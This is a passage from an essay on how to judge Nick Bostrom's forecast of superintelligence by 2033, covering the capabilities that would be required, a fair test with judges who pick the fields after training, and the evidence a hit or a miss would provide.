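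None of these inputs was measured, and a well-informed person could reasonably arrive at 15% or 60%. A figure near zero would be hard to defend after the autumn of 2026, as would one near 100% while the best models still have trouble counting objects in a picture.

For Bostrom's date to hold, AI would have to improve in several ways within seven years. It would need to see at least as well as people and make far fewer mistakes on long tasks than it does now. It would have to choose good research questions without a mathematician to guide it, and make discoveries in sciences where experiments are slow and expensive. It would also need social skills that work outside a chat window, and it would have to control robots well enough to match people at physical work. Developers would have to be willing and legally able to keep building stronger models.

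### What would count as success or failure

A fair test would compare one AI system with leading specialists in a large sample of fields. Independent judges should choose the fields after the developers have finished training, so that nobody can prepare for them. The AI would have to win by a wide margin in almost every field. A system that merely thinks like a person at a hundred times the speed would not qualify. The end of 2033 is the natural deadline, since Bostrom named that year in his 2008 postscript.

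People may well disagree about whether superintelligence arrived by 2033. AI might by then make most of the important discoveries in science and still be worse than a good nurse at looking after a patient at home. Some people would call that superintelligence, but it wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition unless nursing counts as one of the few exceptions it allows. The first superintelligence could also be an unreleased model inside a company, and outsiders might learn of it only after the deadline.

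If superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2033, that alone will be weak evidence against Bostrom, because he thought it probably wouldn't. Suppose he meant a 40% chance that it would, and a sceptic says 5%. They would then give 60% and 95% to its not arriving. Someone who had found their views equally credible would afterwards favour the sceptic by only about 1.6 to 1. If superintelligence did arrive in time, the same person would favour Bostrom by 8 to 1.

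We would learn more from why the forecast failed than from the failure itself. If governments halted development in 2029, the missed date would be little evidence about whether the technology could have been ready. If human-level AI arrived in 2029 and was still at about the same level four years later, despite faster chips and heavy investment, that would be strong evidence against Bostrom's claim that superintelligence soon follows. If AI stopped improving well short of human level while computers kept getting faster, his belief that slow hardware had been the main obstacle would look wrong. If superintelligence arrived in 2035, he would have missed by two years in a forecast made 37 years earlier, which few people would consider a serious error.
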